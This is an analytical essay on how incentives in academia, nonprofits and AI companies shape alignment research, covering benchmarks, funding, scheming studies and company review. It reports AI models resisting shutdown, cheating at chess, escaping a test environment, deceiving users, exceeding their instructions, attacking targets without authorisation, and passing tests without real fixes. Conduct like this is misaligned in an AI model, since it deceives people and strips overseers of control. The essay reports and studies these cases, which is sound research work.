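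Most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the gap was only 3.5 points. The study doesn't cover alignment research or establish why academics used older models. Cost, slow publication and habit could all contribute.

Limited access plausibly holds back university work on the core problems, since these concern systems more capable than today's. However, Chen and colleagues found that some results from smaller models carry over to larger ones.

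### What did "Safetywashing" find?

A safety benchmark gives academics a number to improve and a result to publish. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether many of these benchmarks were really measuring how capable a model was:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This one score captured about 71% of it.
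3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The correlation is 1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, for example, swapping the top two in one ranking gives 0.9. These are some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

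| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
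| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They suggest that researchers may also describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

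A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with model capability, because more capable models may really avoid more misconceptions. The argument is that problems like this will shrink anyway as companies build better models, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't.

Academics can also avoid the confusion by comparing one model's scores before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to follow such conventions less once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures, early measures adjusted for general capability, but later work increasingly used measures that didn't.

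The result for QuALITY is weaker evidence about research on supervising AI than it seems. Researchers can use its questions to test how much an AI's help improves a person's judgement of answers, and a correlation between models' own scores doesn't measure that improvement.

### Have safety benchmarks improved since then?

Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. It is unclear how many do, but other researchers have repeated and extended the analysis.

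In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks with the same label, though the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at reasoning.

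Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests did measure something separate. Models that scored well on them tended to do worse on benchmarks for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Desai and colleagues also caution that safety benchmarks with the same label may give conflicting results because words like "bias" cover several different things, not because the benchmarks are badly built.

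The choice of score can matter as much as the test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines two numbers: the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision) and the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and its score is

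F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which attempted to tell the records apart. An academic who trained a model to be more suspicious could report a better score without improving the model's judgment.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks researchers had already identified, with triggers chosen in advance. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Tests for known risks provide little evidence about whether good behaviour carries over to new situations.

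The weaknesses of safety benchmarks are well documented. These weaknesses plausibly also distort university research, because researchers can publish a better score whether or not it reflects better alignment. But the studies documenting the weaknesses compare models and tests, and none examined why academics chose their projects.

### What is the Alignment Journal for?

The Alignment Journal is meant for theoretical work that doesn't suit machine-learning conferences. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This could be a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Editors will normally reject new benchmarks, as well as interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such results can establish.

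The journal also welcomes negative results, such as proofs that an approach can't work or attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason. This could help people who spend years on a core problem, since they might be able to publish what they ruled out.

The journal's founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review is early. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early, would earn $1,200. If the journal accepts a paper, it will publish the reviewers' names unless they opt out. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, so an unfair reviewer could still get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out.

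One reviewer will also write a *reviewer abstract* of one to three paragraphs, for an extra $300 on the same scale. In it, the reviewer will explain the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. A hiring committee would learn much more from this than from an acceptance, particularly if the committee can't judge the mathematics itself.

The Alignment Journal's team tried reviewer abstracts and a simpler payment scheme for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. Authors and reviewers argued less over the abstracts than the team had feared. The journal hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers when it described the trial, so the trial provides little evidence about whether payment improves reviews.

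By early September 2026, the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone in October. It doesn't appear to have published any papers by late 2026. Even when it does, young academics may hesitate to submit, because a committee that knows ICLR may never have heard of the new journal. They also can't publish the same work at a conference, although they can submit a much-expanded version of a conference paper to the journal.

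### Would alignment research be better outside academic publishing?

If academic rewards distort alignment research, researchers could ignore them and publish on blogs and forums, as many people outside universities do. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, and others argue that this has serious drawbacks.

Peer review can catch mistakes that friendly readers miss. People who write only for a small community may believe they are making progress when an outside reviewer would quickly point out that someone has already done the work or that the argument is flawed. Writing for strangers also forces authors to explain their assumptions. Researchers who never learn to do this may struggle to move into academic work later, and academics who might have helped may never see their ideas.

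Supporters of academic publishing also think that individuals will publish too little if they consider only their own interests. Suppose writing up a result properly takes its author 100 hours and later saves the author only 20. If the write-up also saves ten other researchers 20 hours each, the field gains 120 hours overall, but the author loses 80 and so may not write the result up.

Critics reply that researchers already have plenty of reason to produce visible signs of progress. One critic thought that aiming for a machine-learning conference could halve the useful research from some projects, or reduce it further if it changed what people chose to work on. A clear blog post might reach as many machine-learning researchers in far less time.

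No good study compares similar alignment projects with and without peer review, so its benefits and drawbacks are plausible but undocumented. They also depend on the researcher. An academic has to publish anyway, so reaching other academics takes little extra work, while someone at a nonprofit may have to give up months of research to do the same.

Both sides like preprints. Posting one lets other academics find and cite the work quickly, but the author may get much less criticism, which was one of the main reasons for publishing.

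## Which of these incentives act on alignment nonprofits and their funders?

Researchers at alignment nonprofits have to persuade donors to pay them, but they don't have to satisfy a tenure committee, and many never submit to a journal. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, government agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most of these organisations turn to philanthropists who worry about advanced AI. Many of these philanthropists have ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good.

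### Who pays for the work, and who does it?

Many people enter the field through a short fellowship. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit programme that pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and other nonprofits. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme, after which fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 75 of 98 fellows in an earlier round continued into an extension. Some alumni have started their own organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Much of the work appears on arXiv or on LessWrong, a web forum where other alignment researchers discuss it quickly and in detail.

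Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A staff member's appeal for job applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), gives an expected total of about $1 billion for all AI projects in 2026, including policy work.

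Acknowledgments in safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences give a rough idea of how concentrated this funding is. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the 2,328 counted, so one donor dominates the philanthropy but does not pay for most of the field. The donor's real share of papers is probably higher, because the search could have missed some acknowledgements and a fellow might thank MATS without mentioning who funds it. Few people also decide which grants to make. One low-confidence estimate from March 2026 is that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants.

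### How could funding push researchers towards easier problems?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most of the field is *streetlighting*. The word comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where he can see. Wentworth's main explanation has six steps:

1. New researchers get a few months of support from a fellowship or a small grant. Alice spends hers on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob spends his on *debate*, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges.
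2. People who work on the hardest problems usually have nothing to show after a few months. Alice understands her problem much better and correctly realises that she is getting nowhere.
3. These people then leave the problem. Alice moves to AI governance. Others burn out or lose their funding.
4. People on easier problems get visible results. Bob has a small working example and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on.
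5. Funders can see that Bob has made progress on something. They can't easily measure whether it makes humanity safer, so they fund him again.
6. After enough rounds, most of the field works on easier problems, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

Smaldino and McElreath described the same selection effect in laboratories, with academic posts instead of renewed grants. Wentworth accepts that the easier problems could be the right ones, since the same people would stay and leave either way.

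Wentworth makes two further claims that need separate evidence. One is psychological, that researchers turn away from hard problems and justify it afterward, which he calls "flinching away". In his example, Carol, who also studies latent knowledge, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its developers rely on. She wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Later she justifies the switch, for instance by telling herself that the easier version is useful progress. The claim rests on Wentworth's impressions of other researchers, and a critic objected that people in this community gain respect by pointing out new difficulties.

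Wentworth also thinks student effective altruism clubs recruit people without enough technical background, and that the hardest problems need roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. But according to a reply that gave MATS's perspective, undergraduates made up only about a fifth of the fellows in four recent MATS programmes, and around half of those admitted were working professionals.

The remedy depends on which claim is right. Two more years of funding would help Alice, if her problem can be solved at all, but Carol would probably spend that time on more easy problems.

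### Is the selection argument right?

The first step, that fellowships are short, is well documented. About three-quarters of the group in the extension figures carried on, which suggests that selection after a fellowship is fairly mild. The figures don't show whether the people who dropped out were disproportionately Alices. Funders don't publish their rejected applications, so the claim that they favour Bob is plausible but undocumented.

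The field has changed in the direction Wentworth describes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) finds that the share of events in the field's history concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. But researchers in 2010 had no capable language models to experiment on, and they might have moved to experiments as soon as they could, whatever funders wanted. The amount of foundational work could also have grown while its share fell.

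One practical objection from critics is that work without visible results is hard to fund responsibly. Suppose ten researchers report after six months that they understand a hard problem better but have no results, and one of them would make a real advance with two more years. Supporting all ten for those two years, at $150,000 a year each, costs $3 million. A funder with $1 billion can afford that. But once other people learn this, a hundred may submit the same kind of report, and supporting them all to get the one advance would cost $30 million. The funder needs some way to tell the promising researchers from the rest, and visible results are the most obvious one.

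Tractable work may also be the right work. Language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that would never lead to real understanding, and they were wrong about which approach would go furthest. Alice gave up because she saw no complete solution, but she may also be wrong, since several partial methods together might be good enough.

I think the most serious objection is that the argument assumes the field is mostly misdirected. Wentworth states this assumption openly and refers readers elsewhere for the case for it. Without it, the six steps explain only why people work on tractable problems, which happens in every healthy field. Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard. If most of them are wrong, some will spend years on a problem that doesn't matter, and one critic guessed that this has set alignment back as much as streetlighting has.

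MATS could test part of the argument with records it probably already has. It could classify fellows' first projects by how soon they were likely to give results, then check whether those with slow projects were less likely to get an extension, a grant or a job. It would also need to know whether those who left did so because they lacked money or because they had learned that their idea didn't work.

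### What do fellowships and funders count as success?

MATS admits about 4–7% of applicants. It advises them to build "visible evidence" of their skills, and lists publications, blog posts and open-source projects as ways to show they can do research. Looking for such evidence makes sense when choosing among strangers, but it favours people who have already done work that others can judge quickly.

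*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, examines how well MATS chooses its fellows. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and around 120 received offers. In earlier rounds, a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. The full application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round, so selection involves a good deal of luck, as it does with grant panels.

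References from AI safety organisations predicted selection for MATS better than other kinds of reference did. They correlated only modestly with mentors' later ratings, and mostly because applicants who had them also had other strengths in their applications. The analysis still recommends pointing them out to the people who make the final choice. Doing so would help applicants who already know someone in the field, though there is little evidence that they do better work.

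MATS counts papers as success. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertises organisation-wide totals of more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations, with an *h*-index of 37. MATS later raised the first two figures to more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations. Publication is also its longest-term measure of individual fellows, although MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls this "a narrow outcome". In four earlier cohorts, 113 of 148 fellows had at least one paper on record.

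MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and about 10% have co-founded organisations. Judging a programme by these figures rewards something other than papers, but it wouldn't reveal the problem Wentworth describes. Alice would count as a success, because AI governance is safety work.

Funders say less about what they measure. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving renews earlier grants with a special focus on "ambitiously scaling-up the best performers", but doesn't explain how it identifies them. If it relies on visible results, this is Wentworth's fifth step with larger sums. Its staff also say they have more money than time to investigate proposals. Someone with an hour to assess an application will find it much easier to approve legible work than a half-formed idea about latent knowledge.

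Because of the same shortage of good proposals, Coefficient's staff identify gaps in the field, recruit someone to fill them and help that person start an organisation, which most academic funders don't do. A funder could use this approach to put people on a neglected core problem and promise them several years to work on it. The examples in the appeal are more practical, such as better monitoring of models' written reasoning and more outside auditors. To free up staff, Coefficient closed an open call for governance proposals, so outsiders have one less way to suggest gaps its staff haven't noticed.

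Manifund, a smaller funder, lets individual experts choose grants. In *Regranting in 2026*, it counts Apollo Research among its successes because Apollo grew from eight people to about forty and, by Manifund's estimate, raised around $20 million. An organisation can grow like that through excellent research or through skill at raising money.

### Does a small circle decide what everyone works on?

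Few of the biomedical stars whose deaths drew outsiders into their fields had direct control over grants or journals, but alignment's leading funders and mentors have more direct influence. Coefficient Giving has funded MATS since 2019, and its grantmakers also mentor MATS fellows. One of these grantmakers, Jake Mendel, used to work at Apollo, which MATS alumni co-founded and Coefficient helped to fund. MATS says fellows who join the grantmaking team may pitch "important neglected work" to potential grantees. The publication Transformer warns that such close ties can lead to groupthink, and it also gets most of its money from Coefficient.

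This makes a second funder less likely to support a good idea that the first one rejected, though none of it is improper and a small field can hardly avoid it.

The rise of *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, is the usual example of a small group setting the agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it "misguided" and attributed the enthusiasm to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In 2024, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why their colleagues had joined in, giving reasons that included "Students need advisors" and "Funders need grant recipients".

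Money can't be the whole explanation. About three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference count had no ties to the listed funders or safety organisations, and interpretability was the largest topic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks researchers are drawn to curiosity-driven science and methods that feel clever. Even a defender of Wentworth's argument thought interpretability might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

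In late 2025, the DeepMind team partly withdrew from this work. It had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, extra models that try to separate a network's internal activity into a few understandable parts at a time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits that it measured progress badly. It tracked how accurately the parts could be recombined to reproduce the original activity. Researchers kept improving this score, but nobody knew how good it had to be before the tool became useful.

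The team learned more once it tried the tool on specific tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. A simpler method also did at least as well at stopping a Claude model from recognising tests. Autoencoders were still good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the field's level of investment in them.

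This is an example of Goodhart's law, but it's poor evidence that eminent people were protecting their ideas, because the team was among the best known in the field and publicly changed its mind within about two years. Admitting such a mistake may be harder for a nonprofit that has just won a grant to build autoencoders. It is unknown whether funders kept supporting interpretability after the evidence became unfavorable, or rejected better alternatives.

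The team's new approach risks stopping work too soon, because it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if there are no signs of progress. Alice would have had less time under this approach than she had in her fellowship. The team replies that researchers can choose to continue or try another approach to the same problem, and that people more often persist too long than stop too soon. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by such tasks leads researchers to keep whatever improves a score rather than whatever helps people understand the model.

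### Is research on scheming repeating an old mistake?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts to teach apes human language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. On first seeing a swan, she signed "water bird". By 1978, many researchers believed they were close to a breakthrough.

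The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim, and that his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumbled request for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funders abandoned the field.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper comparison groups or don't define what would count as scheming. Some describe a model as lying when it may have made a mistake. Most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group that already expected AI to be dangerous, which raises the risk of groupthink.

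In one example from Summerfield and colleagues, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to allow a shutdown, and the model sometimes disables the shutdown. They suspect the model does this only because the instructions conflict. A model might waver in the same way, without alarming anyone, if it had to recommend one dessert but also learned that another was better.

The DeepMind team tested this explanation on its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown, so confusion doesn't explain every case.

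Other findings hold up better. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. They also think scheming is possible and worth studying. A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the call for better controls, but argued that a single example can show that a model is capable of something. The later break-ins by Claude models happened on real systems rather than in invented stories, but they don't establish that the models were scheming.

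The comparison supports a different worry from Wentworth's. The ape researchers chose an ambitious question and tested it badly, partly because a positive answer would have made them famous. Alignment nonprofits may face a similar temptation, since alarming results attract press coverage and their donors already take the danger seriously. Summerfield and colleagues document weak methods and suggest motivated reasoning, but they don't show that funding caused either.

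Alignment researchers also have some protection that the ape researchers lacked. They usually share their data and code, and this criticism came from an institute whose own staff mentor MATS fellows. But Terrace spent long hours reviewing the videos of Nim, and a fellow with ten weeks to produce something visible may not have time to check their work as carefully.

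## Which of these incentives act on alignment teams inside AI companies?

An alignment researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have to win a new grant every few years and has little need for citations. The main pressures come from the company, which wants to release better products than its rivals, protect its reputation and its secrets, and satisfy regulators.

These pressures sometimes favour alignment research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to improve it.

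### Which topics did companies have little reason to study?

Delaney, Guest and Williams worked on the study at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then considered whether each topic would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. These are some of the topics:

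| Topic | Share of papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human judgements | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Explaining models' internal workings | 24% | Attracts researchers and may help with future rules |
| Coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 11% | Helps satisfy regulators |
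| Designing new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 3% | Any benefit is distant, and the first versions may be less capable |
| Building models that misbehave on purpose, to study them | 1% | Could alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Preventing harm from AI systems interacting | 0% | It may be unclear which company is to blame |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | Could let a company use models it doesn't fully trust |

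The papers fit the incentives fairly well, but Delaney and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the incentives rather than measuring them. Other explanations are also possible. For example, Anthropic wrote most of the papers on models' internal workings, which may reflect its founders' interests more than its business. The search found no papers on interacting systems, partly because it missed relevant work at DeepMind.

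The largest category includes both research on debate between AI systems, which bears on the core problems, and routine improvements to chatbots. Debate might one day help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it wasn't ready for use in products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the routine work because it brings benefits sooner and more reliably.

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies", a review of work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, predicted that three topics would stay neglected: designing safer AI systems, studying deliberately misaligned models, and making interacting AI systems safe. It also predicted more work on control, which aims to prevent harm even from misaligned models, if outsiders showed that it was promising. According to Arb Research, all three companies now work on control.

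The prediction about deliberately misaligned models looks more doubtful. Anthropic has since published its blackmail experiments, which used ordinary models in staged situations and so don't quite belong in the same category. But a company that feared bad publicity or legal liability would have had even more reason to withhold those results, because they concerned its own products. A fair test of all three predictions would sort the papers published since July 2024 in the same way.

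### Do companies avoid studying the harm their products do?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of papers, with 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities.

They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment". A language model then checked the results, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and sorted them into eight categories. Company papers increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release. Until at least March 2025, safety research on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, was "notably absent". This fits the prediction about interacting systems.

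In a separate search, Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on high-stakes uses and risks of AI products, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers (about 4%) covered these subjects.

That 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not of their safety papers. The search could also miss papers that don't use its search terms. The figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only slightly higher, at 6%. Commercial incentives may explain the difference, but they can't easily explain why both figures are so low. That is probably partly because outsiders lack data on how people use AI products, and Strauss and colleagues want companies to share more of this data.

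The study gives little support to the claim that companies neglect the core alignment problems. About 16% of company papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers, and the companies concentrated on alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues think this emphasis comes partly from commercial motives and partly from a philosophy of prioritizing unlikely catastrophes over everyday harm. Someone who worries mostly about very capable AI might think this emphasis is right. The categories are too broad to show whether the alignment papers addressed core problems or made chatbots more pleasant to use.

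### How does publication review affect research?

Paper counts leave out work that companies don't publish. Some secrecy is sensible, since a paper on how a model resists attacks may help attackers. But a company may also hold back a safety method because the method makes models more capable and rivals could copy it.

Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and suggested competition may be one reason. Publication also fell noticeably at several universities, so secrecy probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

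A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The process affected which projects people took on, because they didn't want to spend months on something they might never be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI would become faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

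The effect of incentives on researchers' choice of problem is rarely documented so directly. Postdocs similarly avoid projects that won't produce papers, but here the obstacle is the employer's lawyers and press officers. However, the evidence is anonymous testimony about one company, and the article doesn't include OpenAI's side. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects this would be harder now.

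OpenAI has also published unflattering results, such as those on monitoring GPT-6 Astra, so publication review doesn't block all bad news. It is unknown how many projects researchers at OpenAI or its rivals never start because they expect trouble with review.

Companies can also have a say over outsiders' work. Anthropic, for example, held a veto over METR's review but did not use it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements, which include rules on publication and on settling disputes. How those rules work in practice will matter a lot, because an assessor who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one.

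### What happened to OpenAI's four-year promise?

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Some of the research continued at Anthropic, where Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, went to work on using AI for safety research.

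The four years don't end until 2027, but few people at OpenAI now write as if a solution were close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026) says the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano also cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months.

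OpenAI's more recent commitments are about how it will proceed, not when it will have a solution. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the essay to mean that OpenAI will hold back from training larger models when necessary, even if its rivals don't.

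Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally, they would produce a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet promising to meet that standard.

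Outsiders can check a company's promise to produce documents more easily than a promise to solve alignment, and keeping the first doesn't depend on a timely breakthrough. But a company could produce the documents without getting any closer to solving the core problems. Clinical trials played a similar role in gene therapy's cycle of promises.

It is unclear whether the 2023 promise brought OpenAI any money or staff it wouldn't otherwise have had, but its end shows that a company can close a long-term project well before the deadline. Researchers there don't have to renew grants, but they also lack the guarantee of four years of work that a grant can provide.

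### Does failed alignment now cost companies money?

By 2026, poor alignment had become expensive. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company's new monitoring required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

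In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company gave up a valuable product. People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

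The news also came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expects some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

Companies now probably have a financial reason to care about alignment. If a company can't sell a model that deceives people, the researchers who fix the deception are worth a lot to the company. Academic alignment researchers rarely get such a direct reward for making a system behave better.

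### Does it pay to solve the problem or to pass the test?

OpenAI plans to use the same base model for future versions while it works on the failings, according to Jackson. The company could address them by finding out why the model deceives people, or by training it on situations like those in the tests until its scores improve. The second approach worked badly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well on the blackmail test but misbehaved elsewhere.

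Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of delay costs a company $1 billion. A quick fix takes 3 months and leaves a 20% chance of a serious incident after release. A thorough fix takes 12 months and leaves a 2% chance. If an incident would cost the company $10 billion, the average costs are

quick fix: 3 + 0.2 × 10 = $5 billion

thorough fix: 12 + 0.02 × 10 = $12.2 billion.

The thorough fix becomes cheaper for the company only if an incident would cost it more than $50 billion. An incident might do far more damage than that to other people, but a company that considers only its own finances will ignore any harm it doesn't have to pay for. Competition makes this worse because a delay costs the company more when customers can switch to a rival's new model.

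The example also assumes that managers know how likely an incident is after each fix, but much of their evidence comes from the tests. If both fixes get the same score, managers may conclude that the thorough one wasted nine months.

Frequent releases may add to the pressure. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September 2026 and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for the following month. Researchers whose work has to be ready for the next release have much less time than a three-year grant would give them. But not all alignment research is tied to a release, and nobody has shown that release dates draw researchers away from the core problems.

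Failures outside the tests push companies towards a more thorough fix, because a better test score won't undo a break-in at another organisation. Companies could also spend less on monitoring if they trusted their models. Tests by outsiders also help, because a company can't easily train a model on questions the company hasn't seen. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

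These costs give companies a reason to prevent the kinds of failure they have already seen, but much less reason to work on failures that would first appear in far more capable models, because those failures haven't caused any losses yet. Some core alignment problems may be of this second kind.

### What if companies stop releasing their best models?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 2026), Madison Mills reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

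Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

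The employees see things that outsiders can't, so their fears deserve attention. But anonymous sources may be more worried than their colleagues, and Mills doesn't say what share of staff agree with them. Their fears about what executives will do are also predictions, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against those predictions, at least for that model.

Staff are also debating whether to restrict future models to internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it could weaken the incentive that the cancelled release created. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research, so it would still profit from a model that had failed the tests for release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests among its precautions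 for internal use. A failed test would have to stop the company from using the model, even if its own researchers wanted to use it.

### Do companies get locked in to their own models?

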